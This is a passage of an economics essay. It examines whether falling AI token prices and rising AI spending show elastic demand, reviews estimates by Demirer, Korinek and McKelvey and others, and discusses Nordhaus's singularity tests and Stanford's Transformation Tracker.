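Sellers usually charge businesses for AI by the *token*, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this the *Jevons paradox*, in which people spend more on a resource because it has become cheaper to use. The paradox requires a price elasticity above one, which is also Nordhaus's condition for a good to gain share. But an elasticity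 can't be calculated from these figures because they cover different periods, about three years for price and half a year for spending.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-source model there at different prices. They examined how each seller's daily sales changed with its price, so differences in quality between models could not distort the comparison. In their preferred regression, with 32,539 daily observations, a 1% lower price goes with 1.11% more tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.54.

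This elasticity describes demand for one seller's version of one model, not demand for AI as a whole. A seller that cuts its price takes customers from rivals with an identical product. If all sellers cut their prices together, total use would rise by less. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose the seller for customers, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave the long run open, since firms may take months or years to decide how much to use AI. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, does not mention the elasticities.

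A new AI model can grow by replacing an older one, as word processors replaced typewriters. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use on OpenRouter grew by almost as much as use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, and other companies' models lost little. An economist who looked only at the new model would see rapid growth, although total use of AI had barely changed.

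Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated spending across the whole American market. They used data centres' electricity consumption to work out how many hours AI chips had run, then valued those hours at the rates for renting such chips. Their estimates were $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, about 0.7% of GDP.

To measure prices, Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of performance on standard benchmarks. At a fixed level, the price per token fell by about 97% a year. Models also write longer answers every year, and after adjusting for this, they estimated a decline of about 94% a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. The 94% figure covers *inference*, which means running finished models for users. For training new models, they used a slower decline of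 about 65% a year.

Without the quality adjustment, prices hardly fell. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly stable in 2025, because customers kept moving to better models.

### Why rising spending does not prove elastic demand

Nordhaus's test checks whether spending rises while the price falls. His share formula gives a price elasticity of about 1.3 for a 2.4-fold yearly rise in spending and a 16-fold yearly fall in price. But the same formula gave 5.6 for internet access in the 1990s and 2000s, when households were going online for the first time.

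AI is at a similar stage. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms still use AI little or not at all. Firms that start using it for reasons unrelated to price also add to spending. If the true price elasticity were 0.8, the price decline alone would have cut spending by about 43% a year. But if demand also grew 4.2-fold each year for other reasons, spending would still rise 2.4-fold a year, which matches Korinek and McKelvey's estimate.

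Their price index makes this confusion more likely. It includes a new level of performance only from the month after the first model reaches it. When a model can do a job that no earlier model could do at any price, spending on that job enters the data without a matching fall in price. The extra spending then looks like a strong response to cheaper versions of older models.

Much of the money is also investment. Korinek and McKelvey assume, for lack of better data, that half of all AI computing goes to research and training. Companies pay for that half because they expect future sales, not because users have responded to today's prices. Investment in equipment has also risen. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025,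 and that forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion.

Most AI buyers are firms rather than households. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or roughly $280 billion in total. Demirer and colleagues studied business purchases and left out consumer subscriptions to chatbots. A firm buys more AI if AI can replace workers, software or other inputs, so its response belongs to the supply side of Nordhaus's analysis.

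The share test has a counterpart for firms. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital as the rental price of that capital falls. A rise relative to labour's share would point to an elasticity above one. They expect the share to lag, because firms must reorganize their work before they can make full use of AI. National accounts also treat many cloud subscriptions as running costs rather than capital, which hides part of firms' use of AI.

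### Growth that the tests would miss

Households may benefit from a firm's use of AI without buying any AI themselves. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle claims and lowers its premiums. A household that keeps the same policy spends less on insurance and no more on information goods. The price of insurance and its share of spending have both fallen, which counts as inelastic demand in Nordhaus's regression, even though AI has made the household better off.

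Korinek and McKelvey calculated that if all the measured improvement in AI services had passed into final goods, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present these figures as upper bounds, since nobody knows how much final output rises when AI gets better at benchmarks.

A more serious problem arises if AI enters the slow sectors. Past elasticities describe how households chose between, say, computers and teaching when computers could not teach. If AI can teach or help with care, productivity in those sectors starts to grow, and total growth can rise without consumers shifting their spending. Inelastic demand makes this effect larger, because it has left most spending in the slow sectors. If those sectors account for 80% of spending and their productivity growth rises from zero to 5% a year, total growth rises by 4 percentage points.

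In the extreme case, every sector improves by 25% a year. Relative prices then stay the same, and so do spending shares if income effects are absent. The economy grows faster than Nordhaus's 20% threshold, but the demand-side tests don't detect it. His tests of productivity growth would, which is a good reason not to read the consumer test on its own. Nordhaus's reply to Simon rests on a similar condition, that productivity should accelerate greatly if computers can do *everything* that people do. Past consumer behaviour is poor evidence about whether AI will meet that condition.

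The tests could also warn too late. Suppose an AI service accounts for 1% of consumer spending and its price falls by 94% a year, so that each year a dollar buys 16 times as much of it as the year before. That is a continuous growth rate of about 280%, so a 1% share adds 2.8 percentage points to consumption growth. The next table shows the result after five years if the price keeps falling at that pace and no other good improves.

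| σ | AI's share after 5 years | Consumption growth at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25% | 0.7% a year |
| 1 | 1% | 2.8% a year |
| 1.1 | 3.9% | 12% a year |
| 1.25 | 25% | 100% a year |

At such speeds, a small difference in σ determines whether growth gets a temporary boost or explodes, and the estimates by Demirer and colleagues are far too imprecise to show which would happen. There would also be little time for a warning. With σ at 1.25, AI's share would take a little over three years to rise from 0.1% to 1%, and less than three more to reach 6.5%, where consumption growth passes 20% a year. Nordhaus's regressions cover about two decades at a time, much longer than this entire rise.

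These growth rates depend entirely on the quality adjustment. Korinek and McKelvey warn that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, partly because people use powerful models for simple tasks. Buyers also do not seem to treat models with equal scores as equally good. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, yet they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens customers bought on OpenRouter in December 2025. If a year's progress is worth as much to households as a 30% price cut, a 1% share adds 0.36 percentage points to growth instead of 2.8.

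Official statistics could err in the other direction. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. If official figures miss the improvement in quality, a growing share of spending on software could look like inelastic demand, as with medical care. The regression also omits free AI services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the yearly consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion, or about 0.8% of consumer spending.

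### Slow sectors and the case for the tests

Nordhaus's defenders can point to the history of computer chips. Korinek and McKelvey note that the output of chips, adjusted for quality, grew enormously for decades while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable. Prices fell about as fast as output rose. A forecast of explosive growth based on chip output would have been wrong, and a forecast based on the spending share would have avoided that mistake. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may turn out differently because chips made workers more productive, whereas AI could replace them.

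Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave a theoretical reason for caution in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Their model applies Baumol's cost disease to automation. Production requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, and when automation makes some of them very cheap, their share of spending falls. Growth then depends on essential tasks that are hard to improve, so machines can take over more and more work without growth exploding.

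The closer σ is to one, the less the slow tasks limit output. Suppose AI makes half of all work, measured by its cost, free. If the two halves must be used in fixed proportions, output can at most double. It can grow at most fourfold if σ is 0.5 and about a thousandfold if σ is 0.9. Inelastic demand therefore does little to limit growth when σ is just below one and AI can do a large part of all work. If AI affects only 1% of spending, a σ of 0.9 limits the total gain to about 11%. Much of the disagreement is about whether to calculate the limit from today's spending on AI or from the cost of all the work it might do.

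*Data-Driven Automation* describes how growth could explode even when tasks substitute poorly for one another. In its model, doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy keeps putting resources into those that lag behind. This work produces the data machines need to catch up, which helps automate those tasks. Once firms can also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

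Labour and capital need not be easy substitutes in the economy as a whole at any point along the way. An economist could therefore measure an elasticity of substitution below one, conclude that growth will stay bounded, and be wrong. But the model assumes that data can eventually make machines competitive at every task. If some essential tasks resist automation however much data people produce, the argument of Aghion, Jones and Jones applies again. Even in the model, automation can be slow. Without capital accumulation, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more gradually, so some human work remains for a long time.

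Robin Hanson defended Nordhaus's paper for its method. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he wrote that it "sets a good standard for future efforts" and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better. *Data-Driven Automation* partly answers him, because its model does not need the high elasticity between capital and labour that Hanson thought the data contradicted. But a model can fit slow growth today without predicting fast growth later. To meet Hanson's standard, it would have to include predictions about what we would observe before the explosion, such as machines catching up in tasks where they used to lag.

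The forum discussion of *Are we approaching the singularity?* was similarly divided. One participant accepted weak productivity growth and the slow rise of information capital as evidence against an early singularity. On economic arguments alone, this participant would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance that it comes soon. One objection was that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. A participant countered that acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, so several stagnant decades are a reason to expect a delay of at least 20 to 40 years. This argument supports watching total growth more than it supports watching what consumers buy.

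### Stanford's tracker

Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab have turned part of Nordhaus's list into a regularly updated set of statistics, the Transformation Tracker. Their *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six supply-side indicators in the 2021 article: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It adds nine others, including interest rates and electricity generation, but none of the twelve tests consumer demand.

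The lab dropped the elasticity between capital and labour because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because explosive growth could eventually lower the ratio rather than raise it, as each machine produces more. The lab plans to add growth that official accounts miss later, but this is hard to track because there are no regular estimates.

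The lab rates each indicator by comparing its latest one-year average with values simulated from a statistical model of the years up to 2019, with any trend held flat from 2010. An indicator counts as mild evidence of transformation if it reaches the 80th percentile of the simulations, and as strong evidence at the 95th. On July 1, 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

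The two results rated strong are weaker evidence than they appear. They concern capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, both of which were already rising before generative AI. Because the simulations hold trends flat from 2010, a series can be rated strong just by continuing its earlier rise. An explosion would have to appear in the growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity, and all three remained neutral.

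The Federal Reserve (2026) reached a similar view later that month. It found limited signs of broad transformation in output and labour data, and proposed indicators to track whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or spread to jobs and productivity.
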